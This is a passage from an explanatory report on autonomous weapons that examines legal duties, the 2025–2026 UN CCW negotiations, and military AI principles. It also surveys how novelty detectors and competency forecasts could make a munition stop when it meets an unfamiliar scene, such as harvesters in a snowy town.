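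The law already accepts much the same reasoning for artillery. A crew cannot recall a shell, and it doesn't break the law if a bus turns onto the target road while the shell is in the air, provided the decision to fire was sound given what the crew knew. Comparing the munition to a shell is a weaker defense the longer the munition searches and the wider its search area. A shell lands near the place its crew chose, usually within a minute or two, while the munition may pick its target half an hour later from among things that nobody in the brigade has seen.

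Another part of Article 57 may provide a stronger legal basis for self-assessment. It requires planners to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing weapons. Suppose a brigade has two versions of the munition, and one breaks off its attack when an onboard detector rates the scene as unfamiliar. Near a town in winter, planners would need a good reason to launch the other version. But this duty doesn't oblige a state to develop such a detector. The duty is also weaker if the detector makes the munition skip most of the tanks, because feasibility depends partly on military needs.

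### Limits set before launch

Commanders can argue that they meet all these duties by limiting where and when they use the weapon. If the area contains only tanks, the software can't mistake a harvester for a tank. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, developed this approach. It recommended controls on the weapon's targets, area and duration, and on the environment, such as keeping civilians out. It also recommended supervision by people who can step in, which is the only one of these measures that requires anyone to notice a problem during the attack.

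The protection a time limit gives depends on traffic. Suppose that scouts confirm that a box contains only tanks, and that other vehicles then arrive at random. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of arrivals per minute. On a back road with one vehicle every two hours, the chance is about 4 percent in five minutes and 22 percent in half an hour. On a road with one vehicle every ten minutes, it is 39 percent in five minutes and 95 percent in half an hour. A brigade that gives the munition five minutes over the back road hardly needs self-assessment. On the busier road, keeping the chance at 4 percent would require a window of about 25 seconds, and a munition that has to search for its target can't do much in that time.

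The calculation also assumes that the scouts were right about what was there at the start. In the snowy town, the harvesters were already in the yards, so no time limit would have protected them. The brigade needed either a different box or someone who knew to ask about farm machinery.

The UN group's December 2025 draft largely adopts the commanders' reply. Under the draft, states should make sure the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The draft prohibits using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires.

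That prohibition comes close to addressing the problem of unfamiliar scenes, since a commander cannot anticipate what the software will do over a town unlike anything in its training set. But it applies only to the decision to use the weapon. A commander who reasonably expected open steppe would probably have complied, and no clause in the draft requires the munition to react if the area turns out to be a town. The draft would have states ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A timer that sets off the charge when the fuel runs out would seem to satisfy that provision.

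### What reviewers ask of learned systems

If the commander has to anticipate a weapon's effects, the reviewer needs evidence that a commander can do so. In 2021 the ICRC called on states to rule out autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended language in a July 2026 version of the UN draft under which a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets would have to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also defended testing in realistic and variable environments. Variable environments matter for the munition because a developer could run hundreds of highly realistic trials on the same summer range without testing it in other conditions.

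The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can lose their military status before a strike, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian use. A tank is much less likely to change status, so the restriction reduces one source of error. It would not prevent misrecognition. The munition already attacks only what it classifies as armored vehicles, and the harvester is in danger because the software misclassifies it as one.

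Lawyers have struggled to define predictability. Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland has examined it as a possible legal standard, and his abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He distinguishes technical from operational predictability. The munition's software, for example, may return the same label every time it is given the same image, which makes it technically predictable in one sense, but a commander who doesn't know what is standing in the yards still can't foresee what it will attack. Liivoja also notes that criteria are difficult to set in advance and that being unpredictable to an enemy has military value. He concludes that any future instrument should spell out what predictability requires rather than leave the term undefined.

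A reviewer might ask for error rates in each kind of situation within the expected use, and for an account of what the weapon does outside it. Published procedures are less specific. The US Army's regulation requires developers to submit a description of the weapon, its intended use and test results on its effects. Britain and Australia have published accounts of how their lawyers take part at successive stages of a purchase. In a 2017 SIPRI study of Article 36 reviews, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen urged states to begin reviews early and to involve engineers, since lawyers cannot assess the reliability of an autonomous weapon's software on their own. Most finished reviews are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far these procedures and recommendations lead reviewers to ask about unfamiliar scenes.

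If the developers add snowy pictures and retrain the munition's software, the weights change throughout the model, so its performance in summer may shift too. The approval then rests on tests of software that the army no longer uses. The December 2025 UN draft would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It would also have them ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Reviewers can examine a retrained model before the army installs it, but a model that kept learning in flight could change after they had examined it.

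The same draft lists legal reviews among the steps that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations", although Article 36 already requires most states to conduct them. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, objected to this phrase in March and wanted the whole list, including the testing provisions, to become the basis for binding rules.

### British, NATO and multinational commitments

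Several governments have also adopted principles for military AI. Britain's defense ministry issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024 to put five principles from 2022 into practice. The reliability principle calls for systems to perform as expected within acceptable parameters. It also calls for regular review and testing of those parameters, particularly when systems learn over time or the military deploys them "in new contexts". This recognizes that a change of setting can make earlier test results unreliable, but it relies on people to notice the change and test again. That would help a brigade that moves from steppe to farmland, but not a munition that crosses from one to the other in a single flight, because people couldn't retest it on the way.

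British policy also rules out weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry accepts that people can exercise this involvement by supervising the system in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand. Restricting the system to a set area and time window could therefore satisfy the policy, much as planning can satisfy the American requirement for appropriate human judgment.

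NATO adopted six AI principles in October 2021, including one on governability that resembles the Pentagon's Governable principle. Under it, AI applications will "allow for" detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the Pentagon's version, the AI itself has the ability to detect those consequences. NATO's wording makes it easier to leave detection to a person, because an application can "allow for" detection by showing its operator a clear picture. NATO's reliability principle covers testing within well-defined use cases, which again leaves out situations beyond them.

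The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have since endorsed it. The first version said that states should engineer military AI to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The revised version of November 2023 lists this ability as an example of the safeguards that states should put in place against failures, so a state can now follow the declaration by choosing a different safeguard, such as a short time window. Under the revision, states should also make sure, for instance through monitoring, that systems that keep learning have not lost critical safety features. For a munition with a novelty detector, that would mean checking the detector again after each update.

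A munition that destroys itself on impact has to react to some sign before the strike, such as an unfamiliar scene. The NATO principles, the declaration and the Pentagon's Governable principle don't mention any such sign.

### How the UN text lost "predictable" and "reliable"

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 it worked on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

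Its drafts relied on people to know a weapon's limits. Under the December 2025 version, states should use testing and training to ensure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's "capabilities and limitations". This wording had been softened by the final week of talks. On September 3, 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that such an understanding is hard to guarantee and that the new wording would ensure only that it is possible, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the same paragraph, apparently including predictability and reliability, as agreed concepts in the law of war. He had kept the paragraph, with clarifications, because it mattered to many other delegations. Switzerland called the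 text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions.

The next day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors and removed the language on operating in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays this account from the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The two delegations also removed a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

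Several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble the deleted ones, as 谭 (2026) noted in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that also draws on the Post. American officials may have objected less to the substance than to fixing it in an international text while their own directive was under revision. At a meeting the following week, Russia's delegate openly argued that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of human control, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

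Losing the words "adequately predictable" probably changes little in law for the munition, since the text was not binding and indiscriminate weapons are banned anyway. But reviewers lost a shared reference point. If an agreed text had included those words, a lawyer could have asked a program office to show that the software met that standard in snow. By the chair's account, the adopted text does require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A lawyer can use that requirement to ask nearly the same question, but a developer could answer with a manual that lists snow as untested.

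The report that the group adopted on September 4 also describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that work together and are "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly effect without a human operator stepping in. Unlike the American definition, which depends on how people use a weapon, the UN wording depends on what the weapon can do, so the munition would seem to qualify even when its operator sends it after one particular column.

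Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that states may also have to review sensors and software that are not weapons themselves, if every part that might contribute to a strike counts as a component of the weapon. In a network of sensors and analysis software, the parts that combine to produce a strike may change from one attack to the next and can't always be determined in advance. The review could then cover a program that drew the box over the town. Counting parts this way would also make limits harder to establish, because a recognition model that works well with one drone's camera may fail with another's, and a reviewer can't examine every pairing.

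### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow the group's report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

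On November 21 the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will not decide whether the instrument should bind them until the group has drafted it. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

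The group could use the two years to restore the words "predictable" and "reliable", or go further and draft a requirement that a weapon stop when it meets a situation it cannot handle. Either change would need the consent of the two governments that reportedly removed the weaker wording in September.

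## How a system detects that a situation is unfamiliar

A rule that made weapons stop in situations they cannot handle would depend on detecting those situations in flight. Engineers usually try to do this with a novelty detector, which converts each input *x*, such as a camera frame, into a numerical score *S*(*x*) and compares it with a threshold *γ*. If *S*(*x*) is at least *γ*, the detector accepts the input as familiar. Otherwise it flags the input as novel. Most detectors work on a recognition network that is already trained and need no examples of novel inputs, which suits munitions because developers cannot collect images of every unfamiliar situation in advance. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

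### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the confidence figure itself, the highest class probability:

*S*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ = *e*^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the network's raw score for label *k*, *p*ₖ is the share that softmax gives to that label, and Σⱼ is a sum over all labels. That share failed over the snowy town because softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores.

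The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps that level:

*S*(*x*) = ln Σₖ *e*^(*z*ₖ)

The summer tank's raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 give an energy score of 5.1, and the harvester's 3, 0 and −2 give 3.1, so a threshold of 4 would accept the tank and flag the harvester as unfamiliar. But if glare doubled the tank's raw scores, its energy score would rise to 10.0, and the system would treat the image as more familiar than any ordinary tank. The energy score fails whenever unfamiliar input raises the raw scores.

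Both scores also distinguish poorly between hard pictures and novel ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores measure doubt about which known label fits, while a detector needs to establish whether any known label fits. The researchers tested photographs that fit several categories at once in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. These photographs were familiar by definition, yet the scores rated them as more familiar than novel pictures in only about 60 percent of pairs. Pictures of striped textures, which the researchers counted as novel, received as much confidence as familiar pictures. Similarly, the munition might rate a tank half hidden by a barn as unfamiliar and the harvester as familiar.

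A newer approach gives the network labels for things outside its task. It uses models that can measure how well any phrase fits a picture. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, start from this score:

*S*(*x*) = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the sum of *e*^(*s*/*τ*) over the known labels and *B* is the same sum over the extra ones, where *s* is the similarity between picture and label and *τ* is a small constant that sharpens the contrast. If "combine harvester" were among the extra labels, the munition could match the harvester to that label instead of to a known category. However, the method starts with the 2,000 labels least similar to the known categories, so "harvester" might be left out because it is too close to "tank". The full method learns more labels from odd-looking inputs during use, which helps it adapt but gives weapons reviewers the same difficulty as a recognition model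 that keeps learning in flight.

### Distance from the training data

Just before a network scores the labels, it reduces the picture to a list of numbers called internal features. Developers can run all the training pictures through the network, record these features, and later measure how far a new picture lies from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*S*(*x*) = −minₖ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

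Here *h* is the new picture's features, *μ*ₖ is the average of those features over training pictures with label *k*, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. *C* is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, adjusts the differences for this normal variation. If the features vary independently, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10.

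A network could classify a harvester as a tank with 95 percent confidence even though the harvester lies far from every tank in the training data. The distance will be large only if the network's features capture the difference between the two, and they may not. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Sorting the three classes did not require features that separate cats from dogs, so both landed in the same region, and a picture from a familiar class was closer to the training data than a picture of a dog in only 54 percent of pairs. A network that learned to tell tanks from trucks on grass could likewise place harvesters among the tanks.

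The distance also includes features that are irrelevant to what makes a picture unfamiliar. When the researchers kept only the features that best separated one set of novel pictures, the ranking improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features that suited one set could make detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose the right features if they don't know what kind of novelty to expect, such as snow or farm machinery.

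Some detectors measure the distance to the *k*-th nearest training picture instead of to the averages. This works better when one label covers several distinct clusters, such as tanks seen from the front and from the side, but it relies on the same features.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can also train several networks on the same task, varying the random starting point or the sample of pictures, and check whether they agree. A common measure is:

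disagreement = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose two networks each assign a picture a 50 percent probability of being a tank and 50 percent of being a truck. Their average has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network, so the disagreement is zero and the picture is ambiguous. If one network instead assigns 95 percent to tank and the other 95 percent to truck, the average is still 50–50, but each network's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The disagreement is then 0.71 bits, which suggests that the training pictures did not determine how to classify this one.

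Several networks can give the same wrong answer. Valentin attributes this to their structural similarity and notes that softmax can convert very different large scores into nearly identical confidence values. If every network on the munition learned to identify tanks by their tracks and low outline, they would all classify the harvester as a tank. Valentin proposes deliberately building the networks differently so that their outputs diverge on unfamiliar input, but offers this only as a conjecture.

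More training data makes disagreement between the networks a weaker signal of unfamiliarity. As the data pin down the networks' parameters, the disagreement shrinks even on inputs unlike the training data. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the level of a single network. A military that responded to each failure by adding more summer pictures could improve the system's recognition while making it worse at detecting unfamiliar situations.

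### Conformal p-values

None of these scores comes with an obvious threshold. Conformal methods supply one by ranking each new input against *n* familiar pictures that the developers kept out of training:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of these pictures that score *S*(*x*) or lower) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the developers set aside 999 pictures and 19 of them score as low as the new scene or lower. Counting the new scene itself, the p-value is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent, so a detector that flags everything at or below 5 percent would flag the scene. If a new scene comes from the same source as the set-aside pictures, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a wrong flag is at most 5 percent, whatever network and score the detector uses.

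The guarantee doesn't cover novel scenes that the detector misses. A detector that used random numbers as its score would satisfy it while catching only about 5 percent of novel scenes. Valentin also notes that conformal proofs do not hold for samples from another distribution. If a brigade moves from steppe to farmland, the munition may flag far more than 5 percent of the scenes it would have labeled correctly.

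### Obvious and near novelty

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*S*(familiar) > *S*(novel)) + ½ P(*S*(familiar) = *S*(novel))

A coin toss gets an AUROC of 50 percent and a perfect detector 100. Since AUROC averages over all thresholds and a weapon has to use one, researchers also report FPR95, the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is confusing because "positive" here means familiar. FPR95 therefore measures how often the detector misses novelty. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects.

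Many of the published figures follow *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. It separates obvious ("far") novelty, such as close-ups of textures, from "near" novelty, such as new categories that resemble the known ones. The ImageNet results in the table come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Yang and colleagues and uses a different underlying model. SCALE adjusts the network's internal values and then typically computes an energy score.

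| Score | Obvious: AUROC | Obvious: missed (FPR95) | Near: AUROC | Near: missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 85% | 51% | 76% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 63% | 55% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbor | 90% | 34% | 71% | 71% |
| SCALE | 97% | 17% | 81% | 60% |
| Extra labels (TINS) | 97% | 13% | 83% | 58% |

The best detector here misses about one in eight obvious novelties and more than half of the near ones. Other recent results show the same gap. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) reported that SCALE missed 68 percent of a particularly hard near set, and that a detector using the highest class probability missed 74 percent. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), working with ten categories of small photographs, flagged every handwritten digit but missed 37 percent of pictures from a similar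 collection with other categories. The munition would probably flag obvious novelty, but a harvester among tanks is much more like near novelty, so an average over both kinds would make its detector look better than it is.

Detector rankings don't transfer well either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared one design and one set of training pictures but differed in training method. No detector was best in every case. The kind of novelty explained 34 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and network explained another 21 percent. Detection improved with recognition accuracy up to about 76 percent, the accuracy of the standard training method, then declined slightly as more elaborate training raised accuracy further. A program office that retrains its munition on snowy pictures may therefore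 improve recognition but worsen detection, and would have to test the two together again.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the munition examines 1,000 scenes, of which 10 are novel. Its detector catches 90 percent of the novel scenes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It catches 9 novel scenes, misses 1 and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are real. In general:

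share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

*π* is the share of scenes that are novel, *d* is the share of novel scenes the detector catches, and *f* is the share of familiar scenes it wrongly flags. A catch rate of 90 percent is close to the best benchmark results for obvious novelty. The best rate for near novelty is 42 percent. At that rate, the detector would catch about 4 of the 10 novel scenes, and only 8 percent of its alarms would be for novel scenes.

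The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on where the munition flies. If half of the 1,000 scenes were novel, as they might be over the snowy town, the first detector would raise 450 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 percent of its alarms would be real. An operator who had learned over open steppe that most alarms are false could easily dismiss a real one over the town.

Deferring can be correct even when the detector wrongly flags a familiar scene as unfamiliar. Some of the 50 familiar scenes may show tanks under netting that the software would have mislabeled, so stopping there would prevent a mistake.

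### When such detection can be learned

Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They judge a detector by its risk:

*R* = (1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ

*R*ᵢₙ is the share of familiar inputs that the detector gets wrong, *R*ₒᵤₜ is the share of novel inputs that it misses, and *α* is the share of novel inputs during use. Detection is learnable for a given range of possible situations if a single training method, given enough familiar examples, almost always gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk in every situation in that range.

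Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs in every possible situation. One obstacle is overlap, since no score can sort an input that could equally well be familiar or novel. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, and even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Any finite set of familiar examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and novel, so pictures of tanks on grass don't determine whether a tank on snow counts as familiar.

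A detector can reliably catch novel inputs if every one is guaranteed to lie more than some distance *τ* from all familiar ones. It accepts an input only if it lies within *τ* of a training example. It never misses a novel input, because none can lie that close, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both category and style, which fits the benchmark results. They conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

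These theorems cover whole classes of situations, including very difficult ones, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection may be easier on real data. So the theorems do not prove that a particular detector will fail over a particular town. But a developer who promises that a munition will detect anything unfamiliar is assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that may not exist. A snow-covered harvester could easily lie closer, in the network's features, to the tanks in the training data than some real tanks do.

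### Radar images of military vehicles

Open research on recognizing military vehicles often uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tested whether novelty flags predict mistakes on such images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained networks to recognize ten types of vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy noise added. They then tuned a nearest-neighbor detector to flag about 1 percent of images like those in training and tested it on several other image sets. The table gives the range across the four networks they studied closely.

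| Images | Flagged as novel | Correctly labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle (two vehicle types) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Household objects or pure noise | 100% | No correct label |

The detector flagged many of the clean simulated images, which the networks labeled almost perfectly, and far fewer of the real images, on which they made more mistakes. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty detection cannot replace a measure of performance.

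On real images from similar angles, all four networks still mislabeled flagged images 1.6 to 2.7 times as often as unflagged ones. But the least accurate network made about 420 mistakes, and about 220 of them were not flagged. A commander could reasonably want such a detector on board and still refuse to treat a missing flag as evidence that the target is a tank.

The real images come from MSTAR, a collection that American military researchers released in the late 1990s. Its training and test images share backgrounds, so networks can score well partly by recognizing the ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reproduces this effect with a modern network and cites earlier warnings against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. A detector that used such a network's features might flag a familiar tank because the ground is new and accept an unfamiliar vehicle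 because the ground is familiar.

Some radar research uses the word "novelty" differently. *GEPC* (2026) includes a test that treats open sea as familiar and any patch of water with a ship in it as novel. A high score on this test would show that a detector can find targets, but not that it can recognize when a detection is doubtful.

### Novelty or error

The radar results support a broader objection that detectors should target the system's errors rather than "out-of-distribution" inputs. Krumpl and colleagues tested GRAM, a detector that checks statistics from many layers of a network. It separated novel from familiar pictures with an AUROC of about 90 percent, but it scored only 50 percent, no better than chance, at separating correct from incorrect labels on familiar pictures. The highest class probability scored 85 percent on that second task. A munition that relied on GRAM alone would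 get no useful warning about familiar kinds of tank that its software tends to mislabel.

Valentin argues that even perfect novelty detection would not establish whether a system can handle a situation. If no training picture contained an eagle, a landing camera's picture with an eagle in the corner is strictly new, but the software should still find the runway. Listing the acceptable conditions more precisely doesn't solve this, because someone can always add another condition, and even a precise list guarantees little about how the model will perform.

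The thesis offers a definition based on performance instead. It considers all the models that would result from repeating the training with changes such as a new random seed, a different sample of the data or another network design. An input counts as in-distribution if it meets three conditions:

- a correct answer exists for it;
- the models' stated uncertainty is very likely to be reliable for it;
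- the models give similar predictions.

Anything else is out-of-distribution. Snow-covered steppe could pass this test and a snowy town could fail it.

This definition comes closer to the competence boundary but doesn't match it. If all the models gave a picture a 60 percent chance of showing a tank, and 60 percent of such pictures did show tanks, the picture would meet the definition, but few commanders would accept an attack on those odds. The definition is also hard to apply in flight, because nobody is there to supply the correct answer. The munition can directly check only whether its models agree, and they can all make the same mistake. Engineers have therefore also tried to predict errors or mission success directly.

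There is also a good argument for keeping novelty as a detection target. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims hold only within the operating conditions for which developers made them. They distinguish inputs outside those conditions from inputs inside them that the model has not learned. For software that reads European traffic signs, a Chinese sign is outside the approved conditions, while a rare European sign may be inside them even though the model has not learned it. On this view, a munition approved only for summer should stop over snowy steppe, even if it would label every tank correctly, because nobody has shown that it labels tanks correctly in snow.

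A detector could check whether conditions fall outside those the weapon was approved for, or it could measure the system's error. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 gives some support to both approaches. Its clause requiring a weapon to stop or ask its operator for input suits the first, while its broad definition of failure suits the second. A requirement that mentioned only "unfamiliar situations" would let developers build whichever detector was easier.

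### When an enemy chooses the input

These error rates hold only if nobody selects inputs to defeat the detector. An enemy who learns roughly what the munition treats as familiar can make decoys that look familiar, or make real tanks look unfamiliar so that the munition keeps deferring. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists adversarial perturbations (deliberate changes that mislead a model) and electronic jamming among the interference that radar recognition must withstand.

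Such an enemy undermines each kind of guarantee. The conformal limit on false alarms holds only if new scenes come from the same source as the set-aside pictures, and altered tanks do not, so the munition could flag every one of them. An enemy who can move a novel object closer to the familiar ones can also remove the gap that makes novelty learnable. A catch rate of 90 percent is an average over the novel scenes that testers used. If an enemy finds a disguise that the system misses and puts it on every vehicle, the catch rate for those vehicles may be close to zero. The trials against an adapting enemy that Directive 3000.09 requires can expose particular disguises, but they cannot produce an error rate that will hold for the next one.

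## Systems that predict their own success or failure

Some researchers have built systems that estimate their chance of completing a task under present conditions and identify the conditions behind the estimate. A munition with such a system might report a 90 percent chance of hitting a tank on snow-covered steppe, where tanks stand out. On a July afternoon it might report 30 percent, because the tanks are under netting and it has fuel for only four more minutes. A commander can compare these figures with the error rate she is willing to accept, which she can't do with a novelty detector's score because it rates only how unusual an input looks.

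A system's forecast of its own success depends on how its developers define success. If they count an attack as successful whenever the munition reaches the object it selected, then hitting a harvester mistaken for a tank is a success, and a forecast of 90 percent could be accurate. They have to define success as hitting a tank instead, and they need records of trials in which someone established what the munition had aimed at.

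### DARPA's program

In January 2019, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a program on such forecasts. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes learning systems that would assess their own performance as conditions change and report it to the people working with them. Jiangying Zhou, the program manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 percent accurate but has performed the task fewer than 100 times.

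The passenger needs both numbers because a percentage from few trials is less certain. Suppose the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts. A car with a true accuracy of 90 percent would do that well in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 99 attempts, so the second car is almost certainly better, unless its attempts were on easier roads. Similarly, a weapon's record of summer attacks on open steppe would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a snowy town.

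DARPA awarded four contracts worth a total of $20.9 million in September and October 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)*. Raytheon BBN received $6 million, Teledyne $5.4 million, BAE Systems $4.9 million and SRI International $4.7 million. The program was meant to help operators choose among machines and decide when to step in, with three years of research planned, followed by a year of demonstrations on military platforms. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020) described the program's objective as "less about certification", so its outputs were not designed as evidence for approving a weapon.

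BAE delivered the first version of its software, MindfuL, in July 2020. It runs alongside a learning system and, once training is over, needs only the same sensor data. It describes surroundings as mixtures of topics such as "dark" or "rain", keeps a compressed memory of how well the system performed in each mixture, and compares the present mixture with that memory. The size of the difference is a relative entropy:

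difference = Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of topic *k* in the present scene and *q*ₖ is its share in past experience. Suppose past scenes were 70 percent grass, 25 percent dirt and 5 percent snow, and the present one is 5 percent grass, 5 percent dirt and 90 percent snow. The difference is about 3.4 bits. It would be zero if the present scene had the usual mixture. If the difference is statistically significant, the software alerts the operator.

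BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives two sample messages. The first reports that the system has avoided obstacles in sunny, dry conditions 1,000 times with more than 99 percent accuracy. The second reports that it has done so in rain only 100 times with 80 percent accuracy, and recommends manual override. The software bases these forecasts on its record of similar conditions. If it had no record of snow, it could only report that fact, which would be a novelty alarm rather than a forecast. The first release provided only novelty alarms.

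### BAE's published results

Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, tested the later software on a network that estimates how far a simulated self-driving car is from obstacles. The car had to maneuver if an obstacle was within 8 meters. A simulator produced 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and the network trained on half of them.

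The software predicted both the network's accuracy and its "strategy", the pattern of internal activity it uses to process an image. If the network normally shows one pattern in darkness and another in sunshine, seeing the sunshine pattern on a dark road suggests that the network is processing the image wrongly. BAE used four measures that DARPA had set for the program, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) also describes.

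| Measure | What it checks | BAE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the software identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a spread of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Whether its performance forecasts are accurate | 80% with a few broad conditions, 99% with detailed ones |
| Reliability | Whether the system meets the operator's stated requirements | No figure |

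The jump in fidelity suggests that broad labels such as "rain" cover a lot of variation, and that a short message to an operator may be less accurate than the estimate behind it. But all the images came from one simulator, and snow was among the conditions it produced. Planer and Sierchio describe no test in which they withheld a condition from the software and then introduced it. Their 99 percent result therefore supports forecasts in conditions that developers thought to include, but provides little evidence about forecasts in an early storm that nobody planned for.

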